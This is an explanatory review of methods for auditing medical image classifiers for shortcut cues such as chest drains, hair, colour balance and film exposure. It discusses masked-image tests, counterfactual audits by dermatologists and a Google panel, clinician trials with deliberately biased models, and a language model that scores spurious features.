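Researchers more often test a model's accuracy on data from another hospital, but this gives less evidence about any particular cue. Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest networks on complete NIH films. They expected the networks trained without lungs to do badly, because shortcuts often work in only one dataset. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was 0.58 for networks trained with a rectangle over the lungs and 0.72 for those trained on complete films. But it was only 0.53 for networks trained on the lungs alone, which had the least opportunity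 to learn cues from the surroundings.

The networks trained on masked films had never been given a complete film, so some of them may have failed simply because complete films differed from their training images. Such a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than a count of how many sick and healthy patients have the cue.

The same applies to changes over time. Monthly counts of portable films in sick and healthy patients would show whether that particular cue had changed, which a drop in AUC can't show. But a cue that is linked to disease everywhere can still defeat the model's purpose, as chest drains do.

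### Patients who share the cue

Another test compares only patients who share the cue, such as sick and healthy patients who all have portable films. The cue can't help the model separate them, so the AUC within the group measures how well the model uses the rest of the evidence. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues made a comparison like this for collapsed lungs without a drain.

A good AUC within each group doesn't rule out reliance on the cue. If having a portable film added 0.2 to a patient's score, the ranking among patients with portable films would stay the same, and so would the AUC for that group. But many more healthy patients could score above the threshold, so the auditor should also compare false alarms and missed cases between the groups.

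In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues strengthened the link between the view and fluid in the training data. As they did, the share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 7% to 25% and then 59%. The difference in AUC between the two views was 0.08, 0.06 and 0.08, so it did not reflect the model's growing reliance on the view.

A difference between groups doesn't prove that the model relies on the cue either. In an example from Weng and colleagues, films with pacemakers also tend to have text markers, so comparing the groups can't show which of the two the model uses.

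### Varying how much a model encodes

Some attributes are hard to edit or hold constant. Age, for example, changes many parts of an X-ray at once and is also a real risk factor for many diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore change the model instead of the image.

The researchers started with a network that predicts a disease and added a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, they either rewarded or penalised the shared layers for keeping information about age. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, from strong reward to strong penalty. For every network, they measured how accurately a new final layer could predict age and how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms varied with age. They call the second measure unfairness.

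If the networks that encode age more strongly are also consistently more unfair, Brown and colleagues conclude that the training procedure produces a shortcut. Their correlations are below. A positive number means that stronger encoding went with more unfairness:

| Diagnosis and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Original: sick patients 3 years older on average | 0.22 | 0.016 |
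| | Biased: sick patients 11 years older | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| | Balanced by age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original: patients with acne 19 years younger | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The first three rows show that the test responds to a bias the researchers created. They also confirm that encoding is a poor measure of harm. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data, compared with 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

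The acne result is weak evidence that there was no shortcut. The model encoded age and its performance varied strongly with age, but Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of a shortcut. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may be less reliable for them. But the correlation for acne was 0.18, close to the 0.22 for fluid, which they count as a shortcut, and the two fall on opposite sides of the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

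The test bears on legitimacy because Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an attribute's effect that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They leave the user to decide what is considerable. For enlarged hearts, some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the original's use of race had little justification. For fluid, reducing the encoding of age made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate, so someone has to decide whether the added fairness is worth the lost accuracy.

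This comparison is only as reliable as the labels, which may be biased. The test also requires training data, a record of each patient's attribute and enough computing power to train many networks. A hospital that has bought a finished model usually can't run the test and would have to ask the developer for the results.

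## Two audits that put experts to work

Edited images can show that a model's output depends on something in the picture, but a person still has to name what changed and judge whether it is a legitimate basis for a diagnosis. In 2023, two research groups had experts do this and described their procedures in enough detail for others to copy.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) had two dermatologists examine edited images for five skin-cancer classifiers. Three members of that team had also audited the COVID-19 detectors. Lang and colleagues, at Google, had a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists interpret models for eight prediction tasks based on photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays.

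### Five skin-cancer classifiers

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Copy of an academic model known for matching dermatologists | Dermoscopic and ordinary |
| ModelDerm | Academic model from 2018 | Ordinary |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Unknown |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

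A dermoscopic image is a close-up taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. The researchers extracted the two phone apps' models from the installation files. Other developers declined to share theirs. The makers of ModelDerm withheld their latest version, so the audit doesn't cover the ModelDerm that has European approval.

The task was to tell melanomas from harmless growths that resemble them, such as moles. DeGrave and colleagues used 20,260 dermoscopic images from the public ISIC archive and 889 ordinary photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. They used a third set, of 282 photographs, only to measure accuracy, and none of the five classifiers did well on it. This set had more varied skin tones and more rare conditions, and it was the only one known not to overlap with any classifier's training data.

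### How the dermatologists worked

The researchers trained a separate image generator for each classifier and each image set, using a modified form of progressive exaggeration. The generator makes two versions of a real photograph, one that the classifier classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant. Any flaw that the generator adds to every image appears in both versions, so comparing them helps avoid mistaking the flaw for a cue that the classifier uses.

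The original method could also change things that the classifier ignored, and the modification fixed this. To demonstrate the fix, the researchers added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training set, but used a classifier trained on images without the dot. The modified method left the dot alone, whereas the original altered it, which would have misled an auditor into thinking that the classifier used the dot.

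The rest of the procedure had five steps:

1. Keep a pair only if the classifier puts the two versions on opposite sides of its threshold.
2. Have both dermatologists look for visual flaws, and drop an image if either rejects it. Keep a photograph only if its edited versions pass for all five classifiers.
3. Shuffle the pairs from all the classifiers and randomise which version appears on the left.
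4. Have each dermatologist, working alone, say which version looks more like a melanoma and then record what differs between the two.
5. After each has described 100 pairs in their own words, turn the descriptions into a list of attributes. For the remaining pairs, they can choose from the list or add something new.

The final selection had 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs. With five classifiers, that gave each dermatologist 960 pairs. A set of 20 took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent about 24 hours on the reading alone.

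To summarise the answers for one classifier and one image set, the researchers calculated how often the dermatologists noted attribute $a$ in direction $d$, such as "pinker in the malignant version":

$$S_{a,d}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{e=1}^{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{e,i,a,d}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $s_{e,i,a,d}$ is 1 if dermatologist $e$ noted that difference in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. If one dermatologist noted it in 30 of 100 pairs and the other in 10, the score would be 20%. The researchers assigned an attribute a direction only if its score in that direction was more than twice its score in the opposite direction.

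Both dermatologists co-authored the paper, so the blinding matters more. They didn't know which version the classifier called malignant or which classifier a pair came from, so they couldn't easily favour an expected result. But they had to pick the image more likely to show melanoma before listing the differences, which may have drawn their attention to the signs of melanoma they already knew. The form had separate fields for the lesion and the background, though, to remind them to check both.

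### What the classifiers responded to

The dermatologists noted darker pigment in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually made the classifier more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a doctor. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on. All five classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion, and some responded to irregular pigment networks or a bluish-white veil, both of which dermatologists look for.

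The researchers measured how well each dermatologist agreed with each classifier about which version looked more malignant. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less agreement than that. Agreement was generally good, but it was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

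High agreement doesn't show that a classifier and a doctor use the same cues. Suppose the malignant version has a darker lesion and pinker skin. A dermatologist might choose it because of the lesion, while the classifier responds mostly to the skin color. They would agree on that pair but might disagree about a real patient in pink light.

To test the effect of colour without a generator, the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by fixed amounts and recorded how each classifier's output changed. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, which matched the dermatologists' notes. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

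The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, yet DeepDerm reacted most strongly to the colour shifts. The number of pairs in which an attribute appears is therefore a poor measure of how heavily a classifier relies on it, as DeGrave and colleagues warn.

They also take the colour test as confirmation that the attributes in general influence the classifiers. That goes too far, since the test covered only colour. They had no reliable way to add a pigment network, for example, without changing something else. DeGrave (2024) reports in his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, that even the results of brightness tests varied considerably with the method.

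### Brown spots, hair and pink light

Several of the cues lay outside the lesion, and the classifiers often used them in different ways:

| Cue | Effect on the prediction | What it might indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | More malignant or more benign, depending on the classifier | Age or sun exposure |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in ordinary photographs | Place on the body |
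| Skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Place on the body, age or sun exposure |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs | Skin tone, shadow or camera settings |
| Pinker image | More malignant or more benign, depending on the classifier | Lighting or camera settings |

Brown spots have a plausible medical meaning because sun exposure is a risk factor for melanoma. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues point out that no established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma mention them. In the dissertation, DeGrave adds a later study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around moles. That study strengthened the case for the cue, although the classifiers and images had not changed.

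But some classifiers treated brown spots as a sign of a harmless growth. If the later study is right, those classifiers may be using a relevant cue in the wrong direction. This is uncertain because that finding concerns moles, and the classifiers also had to recognise other harmless growths.

Hair and skin grooves may reveal where on the body a lesion is. Palms and soles, for instance, have grooves and no hair. The location can be useful, but a doctor or patient could simply enter it. Hair is also an unreliable sign of location because a patient may shave before taking the photograph.

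Reliance on colour balance has no comparable justification. DeGrave and colleagues call it almost certainly undesirable and attribute it to differences in how people took or processed the images. For someone using a phone app, a different lamp or phone could change the assessment of the same mole.

Darker surrounding skin is the hardest cue to interpret. The generators may have changed skin tone and lighting together, so the images can't show which one a classifier uses. Either would be worrying, because camera makers often tune colour and exposure for light skin, and even a classifier that responds only to lighting could do worse on dark skin.

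The experts' reading of a single image could also change. ModelDerm missed one melanoma, and the altered version that it called malignant had lighter pigment and more redness. In the preprint, the researchers compare the redness to the "strawberry pattern" of a different skin condition. In the dissertation, DeGrave omits this comparison and writes that the redness doesn't match the pink rim sometimes found around melanomas. DeGrave adds that the lesion's lack of other colours may have contributed to the mistake.

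Other wording became more cautious. "Reasoning processes" in the preprint's title became "inference processes" in the title of the journal article, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The researchers write in the preprint that the classifiers depend on various other attributes of the lesion, while DeGrave writes in the dissertation that the analysis suggested this.

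### Google's panel

Lang and colleagues train a classifier, then a StylEx generator to go with it. They use a program to find the attributes that most affect the classifier's output, and ask a panel what those attributes show and why they might help.

Each generator had 5,952 style coordinates, and each coordinate was a possible attribute. The researchers discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. From the rest, they kept coordinates that changed the output by more than 0.15 in a large enough share of images. This left 42 attributes, but the panel had time to discuss only 15 of them in detail:

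| Image | Prediction | AUC | Attributes found | Attributes discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Photograph of the retina | Sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| | High blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| | Smoking | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
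| | Race | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

One expert in each field chose which attributes to discuss, based on whether the change was clear, whether it repeated another attribute and whether it looked realistic, which included being physiologically plausible. Plausibility is a poor criterion for an audit, because traces of a scanner or a hospital's routine may not look physiologically plausible. The experts still chose some attributes of this kind, but we can't tell from the 15 they chose how common such cues were among the other 27.

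In the journal version, Lang and colleagues write that they applied the method to classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more. Four of the eight classifiers fall below that, and those for blood sugar and smoking fall far below. An attribute that influences a weak classifier may be weak evidence about the disease.

The panel had the same six core members for every task: two machine-learning engineers, two experts on social influences on health, a specialist in how people use computers, and a scientist with experience across medical fields. A radiologist joined them for the X-rays, and two ophthalmologists joined for the eye and retinal images. Six of the paper's authors, all current or former Google employees or paid consultants to the company, took part in the sessions.

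The panel studied one attribute at a time in five animated images, which also showed how the prediction changed. The doctors first described what they saw, and the social scientists added their interpretations after reading the doctors' notes. Everyone then separately reviewed all the notes and searched the literature in their own field. Finally, the panel met to discuss the attribute. The organisers prompted the panel to consider causes outside the body, such as the layout of hospital rooms, neighbourhoods and health policy. When more than one explanation was plausible, the organisers recorded the competing explanations and didn't force a consensus.

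### Five attributes and five explanations

In the chest X-rays, enlarging the left side of the heart made the classifier more likely to predict an abnormality. The panel recognised this as a known sign, since heart failure and high blood pressure can enlarge the heart. They rejected the idea that the animation just showed a heartbeat, because only one part of the heart grew. Known signs like this are useful for checking that the method can find what doctors would expect.

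For low haemoglobin, one attribute was black eyeliner. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised both the predicted probability of low haemoglobin and the output of a second part of the model that predicted whether the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and women are more likely to wear eye makeup, so sex is the likely confounder, with eyeliner as the cue.

The engineers first described the attribute only as "eye makeup". A doctor suggested the link to sex, and the social scientists asked whether the result would hold for darker skin or other colours of eyeliner. The panel concluded that developers would have to address this confounding before anyone considered using such a model. That seems right, because a woman could lower her predicted risk by removing her makeup.

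The corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea, is more common in older people, and blood sugar also tends to rise with age. Before the doctors knew which way the ring affected the model's prediction, they expected a thicker ring to go with worse blood sugar. In the model, a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar.

The panel's explanation was selection. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease in Los Angeles, which refers the sickest patients elsewhere. Suppose that 40 of 100 older patients and 30 of 100 younger ones have poorly controlled blood sugar. If the programme refers away 30 of those 40 older patients but only 5 of the 30 younger ones, the rates among those who remain are:

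$$\frac{10}{70}\approx 14\%\ \text{(older)},\qquad \frac{25}{95}\approx 26\%\ \text{(younger)}$$

Older age then predicts better blood sugar inside the programme, although it predicts worse blood sugar among all patients. Lang and colleagues checked plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age in the real data, and report that the plots supported this explanation. A model that uses the ring could therefore work for patients who stay in the programme but mislead a clinic that sees everyone.

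Film exposure depended on how staff took the X-rays. According to the results and the panel's notes, darker, over-exposed films made the model more likely to predict an abnormality. The panel suspected that the cause was portable films, which vary more in exposure and usually show sicker patients. They also asked whether exposure differed between hospitals, a sensible question because the training data combined films from five Indian hospital centres with an American collection enriched with abnormal cases.

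The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. The abstract and discussion attribute the higher probability of abnormality to under-exposure, but the detailed results and the panel's notes both attribute it to over-exposure, which is probably what the panel saw. The journal version repeats the contradiction. Another researcher would need to settle this before trying to reproduce the finding.

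The most promising candidate discovery was a pale eyelid margin, which raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suggested disease of the eyelid's oil glands as an explanation, since it is more common in people with diabetes. But everyone in this dataset had diabetes, so the explanation works only if the glands get worse as blood sugar rises. The panel also listed medication, irritants, hygiene and makeup as possible causes. The classifier's AUC was only 0.70, and Lang and colleagues say the finding would not justify screening based on the eyelid alone.

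### When the explanation points the wrong way

The panel's discussion of race shows how a reasonable explanation can fail. A high collarbone relative to the top of the lungs is typical of portable films. Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates in the United States, so the panel expected them to have more portable films. It therefore expected a high collarbone to make the model more likely to predict that a patient was Black, but it made that prediction less likely.

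A count of the training images suggested a possible explanation. The front-to-back view, the usual one for portable films, made up 75.9% of White patients' images and 68.9% of Black patients' images, which fits the direction of the effect. Lang and colleagues still consider the question open, partly because a curved upper spine can also change the position of the collarbone.

Without the animation's direction, the panel might have accepted the first explanation. It was medically sensible and was based on real differences in hospital care, but it didn't describe these images.

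### How the two protocols differ

| | DeGrave and colleagues | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Two dermatologists | One or two doctors and six other experts |
| What they see | Two versions of an image that may differ in several ways | Five animations that each change one attribute |
| Do they know the model's output? | No | Generally yes |
| How they handle disagreement | Average the two readers' notes | Discuss it and record competing explanations |
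| Follow-up | Direct test of colour, and inconclusive tests of brightness | List of questions for further research, with a few checks of the data |

The dermatologists mostly had to describe what changed, which helps show whether a classifier relies on a cue. Google's panel also had to explain why the cue might correlate with the label. Blinding is less practical for that task because people need to know the direction of an effect and the history of the data. Researchers who had worked with the dataset before provided part of the explanation for the corneal arcus.

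Knowing the output also makes it easier to invent a reason for it. The corneal arcus was useful because the doctors had first predicted a direction and were wrong, which gave them something to explain. An auditor could set up this kind of test by asking experts for blinded descriptions and predictions, then revealing the model's output before the discussion.

Averaging and discussion can each hide disagreement. According to DeGrave, the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. The average score doesn't show whether one or both of them noticed an attribute. In Google's panel, the social scientists read the doctors' notes before writing their own, so a mistaken first description could have influenced everyone who wrote later.

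The panel had a wider range of knowledge than the dermatologists but much less material. It discussed 15 attributes, while each dermatologist read 960 pairs. The dermatologists had no colleague whose job was to ask about clinics, makeup or referral rules, and they judged cues outside the lesion using the medical literature and their own experience.

In *Explaining counterfactual images*, a commentary on the dermatology audit, Lang, Traynis and Liu (2023) endorse using doctors to find medically meaningful features in such images. They are not neutral, since all three co-wrote Google's audit. Neither audit team tested whether a second set of experts would reach the same conclusions.

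### What neither audit can show

Experts can judge only what a generator draws. DeGrave thinks his generators may rarely change the size of a lesion, so the dermatologists could have missed a classifier's reliance on size. They could also have missed rare features such as stitches. StylEx works best on standardised images and can work poorly when backgrounds and camera angles vary. Lang and colleagues give ordinary skin photographs as an example of such varied images, so StylEx might not work well on half of the dermatology audit.

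Google's experts sometimes saw an attribute change but couldn't describe or explain it. Such cases were less likely to reach the full panel because clarity was one of the criteria for choosing attributes. The dermatologists could write anything they liked, but a classifier may use patterns that doctors have no terms for.

The audits also do not show how cues work together. For example, a classifier might use hair only when a lesion is pale, and DeGrave notes that his counts would not reveal this. In the journal version of the Google audit, Lang and colleagues describe their approach as a way to generate hypotheses. They also write that visual features important to the classifier "should" appear in the generated images, while they had written in the preprint that the training "guarantees" it.

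An edited image can show that a cue affects a classifier, but not what causes the cue in patients. Lang and colleagues say their method can't establish causation, partly because it doesn't show whether the supposed cause came before the effect. Making an eyelid paler in an image raises the model's output whether high blood sugar, a medicine or makeup made the patients' eyelids pale. To find out which, researchers could photograph the same patients repeatedly as their blood sugar rises and falls, while recording their medicines and asking them to come without makeup.

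## How far reviewers' verdicts can be trusted

The experts in the two audits had hours to study a model, with no patient waiting. Hospitals more often show the explanation to the clinician who is about to make the diagnosis, hoping she will notice if the model relies on the wrong thing. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians do notice.

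In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. On two cases without a model, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's ratings, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

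| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, which become less dense with age, and left the lungs mostly unmarked. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

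Clinicians lost about 11 points when they used the biased models, and the heat maps reduced that loss by about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have lost about 4 points by using the model.

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. For the biased model, she would have to realise that the colours mark the areas that influenced the prediction, that the marked bones show density, and that density indicates age. Even then she might accept the cue because pneumonia is more common in old people, and so make the mistake of counting the patient's age twice.

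The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026) says there is only thin evidence that heat maps can do this. It also says no earlier study had tested whether explanations catch individual errors better than the model's own confidence score when the model is moved to a new hospital.

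### Treating a patient and auditing a model

The trial measured diagnoses, which are only indirect evidence of what clinicians thought of the model. A clinician can distrust a model and still let its output influence her diagnosis. Unlike the clinicians, an auditor looks at many images, makes no diagnosis, and can ask for an edited image or a count of patients when a heat map looks odd.

People asked to judge the explanations themselves can be much more critical. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heat maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were too broad, fell outside the relevant anatomy or favoured one side of the body. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

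This shows that radiologists notice misplaced highlights when that is their task. But they had no sound model with accurate maps for comparison, so we can't tell whether they can distinguish good models from bad ones or would reject every model.

### Written explanations and trust

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of explanation in two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A classifier's suggestion was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Each person saw one of four versions: the prediction with a confidence score, a heat map, similar pictures with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images.

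| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the classifier was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Every explanation made people follow the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong, and the written ones had the largest effect. They also produced the best overall accuracy, because the classifier was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a worse classifier, written explanations would beat the bare prediction as long as the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time:

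$$13.4\,p-21.1\,(1-p)=8.6\,p-14.6\,(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.58$$

A hospital that compared only average accuracy would therefore choose the written explanations, even though they were the worst of the four for finding out when a model is wrong.

GPT-4V wrote its explanations to support the classifier's prediction. When the classifier called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. Readers also could not tell from the explanations which cue the classifier had used, because GPT-4V could have defended the same prediction if the classifier had relied on a ruler beside the mole.

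In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the skin disease in each of 12 photographs from a list of hundreds of possibilities. Wrong suggestions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the doctors.

That may be true, but the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Without the classifier, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the photographs that the classifier got wrong, following every wrong suggestion could have lowered their accuracy on those photographs by only 11 or 12 points. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial started at 73%, so their accuracy could have dropped much more.

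Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the classifier more than the doctors did. This comparison is better evidence for the effect of expertise, although their measure of reliance has a similar weakness. They call a participant deferential if she was right only when the classifier was right. A doctor who ignored the classifier and made her own mistakes could meet that definition on a task this hard.

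Whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the classifier's suggestion also seemed to matter. Among doctors who got written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. That is a difference of only about four people, because the 153 doctors were spread over eight versions of the experiment. Still, the direction of the difference supports the dermatology audit's choice to hide the classifier's output from its readers.

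### A plausible story for an artefact

A reviewer can wrongly accept a cue because someone has thought of a good reason for it. In medicine, there are many possible reasons. If a skin-cancer classifier uses hair as a sign of a harmless mole, a reviewer can point to the part of the body, and if it uses hair as a sign of melanoma, she can point to age or sex. Google's panel had a sensible explanation for the link between race and a high collarbone until it saw that the model used the cue in the opposite direction.

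The more often reviewers can find a convincing medical explanation for an artefact, the less such an explanation shows that a cue is real. Suppose 20 of 100 unfamiliar cues reflect the disease and 80 are artefacts of the data. If reviewers find a convincing explanation for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, they will accept 18 real cues and 48 artefacts. A convincing explanation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability that a cue is real from 20% to 27%.

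Nobody seems to have measured these two rates for medical reviewers. Researchers could measure them by mixing real findings with invented ones, or by reversing the direction of some effects, and counting how many of the false findings the reviewers explain. If a panel explains nearly all of them, its explanations may still be useful to the auditor as hypotheses, but its approval is weak evidence that a cue is legitimate.

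### A real signal that nobody recognises

Reviewers can also make the opposite error of rejecting a cue because no doctor uses it. The model that predicted knee pain from X-rays would have failed such a review. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a highlighted region could be a new biomarker or a sign of bias in the training data, and that confirming the bias takes substantial experiments.

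Experiments with everyday photographs show that a pattern can be useful even if people can't see it. Researchers altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network mislabel them. They then trained a second network on only the altered photographs, using the wrong labels. It classified ordinary photographs correctly, although every label it had learned from looked wrong to a person. Critics replied that the second network had picked up what the first had already learned. But that information must have passed through patterns that people overlook, since the visible content contradicted the labels.

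Such a pattern could be noise, a real property of the object, or an artefact, which in philosophy of science can mean a regular pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, and a listener who didn't know why would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed. Weather forecasters understand this effect and use it in radar echoes to measure how fast rain is moving.

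An artefact can therefore be good evidence for someone who knows where it comes from. Whether it is useful also depends on the task. When software rebuilds a signal with sudden jumps by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots at each jump. In a heart recording, the overshoot could help locate each beat, but an engineer who used the voltage at the overshoot to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

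Deep learning has no comparable theory of its artefacts. Such a theory would classify the patterns that networks use and state which data and network designs produce each kind. Developers could then predict where a pattern will appear and decide whether to remove it or use it. They have managed this in a few cases. For example, early image generators left faint checkerboards in their pictures, and researchers traced these to the step that enlarges the image and changed that step.

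One suggested method is to train several different kinds of network on the same data and trust a pattern more if they all use it. This would help identify artefacts of a particular network design, but not a spurious cue in the data such as a hospital's metal token, which every network trained on the same X-rays could learn to use.

### Telling a patient's sex from a patch of skin

Much of a model's performance on dermoscopic images can remain unexplained even after a careful search. A close-up of a mole shows no face or body shape, and even trained doctors find it hard to tell the patient's sex from one. Researchers trained networks to predict sex using 45,924 images from the ISIC archive, which also supplied the dermatology audit. The networks reached an AUC of 0.78 on images from other hospitals.

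To find out how, the researchers sorted the images into groups that looked alike and compared the group that the network most often called male with the one it most often called female. Hair was the obvious difference. They then balanced the training images so that hair no longer correlated with sex, trained a new network and repeated the comparison. This time they found a difference in the small stickers that staff place next to a lesion. They also generated 1,000 pairs of images, in which the network classified one image as female and the other as male, and looked for recurring differences. A dermatologist confirmed the list of differences.

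They then measured how much each signal mattered. For hair, they gave the test images different weights, so that hair was equally common in men and women, and calculated the AUC again. The share of the performance that hair explains is

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{original}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{balanced}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{original}}-0.5}$$

Hair alone explained about 37%, and all seven factors (hair, age, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel) together explained about 44%. So after balancing all seven, the AUC would still be about 0.66, and nobody knows what the networks use to achieve that.

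The remaining 56% need not come from signals that only a machine can detect. The researchers recorded hair only as present or absent, so a network could still use its thickness or colour. They also labelled most images with a second network, which made some mistakes. On the other hand, the seven signals may explain less than 44%, because balancing one signal partly balances everything correlated with it.

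Reviewers can't judge a cue they can't name, but they can ask whether the trait behind it has a stable link with the disease. In this archive, the link between sex and melanoma varied with the source of the images. The odds that a melanoma patient was a woman ranged from about half to 1.2 times the odds for other patients. When the researchers built training data with one association between sex and melanoma and test data with the reverse, the classifiers' AUC fell by about 6% when the odds changed from half to double, and by much more when sex predicted the diagnosis perfectly. This is a reason not to let a melanoma classifier rely on hidden traces of sex, even if no one knows what those traces look like.

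### A language model that scores cues

Expert time is expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as reviewers. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, did this for collapsed lungs in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). A chest drain shows that someone has already found and treated the collapsed lung.

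They took 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was a simple formula on top of an existing X-ray network, which they left unchanged. They looked for its shortcuts in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder rewrote the network's activations as 12,288 features. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of X-rays.
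2. For each feature, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the five X-rays where the feature was strongest, with the relevant areas highlighted. It described what they showed and scored how spurious it was, from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers used the features that scored at least 8 to rank a further set of X-rays. Within the sick and the healthy patients separately, they compared the activations for the X-rays that ranked highest and lowest.
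4. They retrained the classifier with a penalty for letting its output depend on the difference.

Before retraining, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same classifier trained on balanced data, where drains were equally common in sick and healthy patients, reached 56.0%. Several versions of the retrained classifier matched or exceeded that.

The improvement from 33% to 56% is real but small in absolute terms. Each group in the test had 25 patients, so the rise amounts to about six people, and a difference of one or two patients between methods means little. Even 56% is poor, because guessing would get about half of each group right.

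Fel and colleagues describe the procedure as autonomous because Claude never saw which X-rays had drains. But in the third step they used 600 X-rays that they had balanced using drain labels, with 150 for each combination of drain and collapsed lung. Every sick patient in the original training set had a drain, so ranking those patients could not have separated X-rays with drains from X-rays without them. An auditor who had never suspected drains wouldn't know how to assemble the balanced set.

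### Where the standard came from

In one of the two prompts they tried, Fel and colleagues also told Claude what counts as spurious, so it didn't have to work this out itself. They told it that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a drain. They listed drains, image borders, printed text and signs of a portable film as spurious, and the edge of the collapsed lung as genuine evidence. Of the 120 features, 24 passed this review as drains or tubes.

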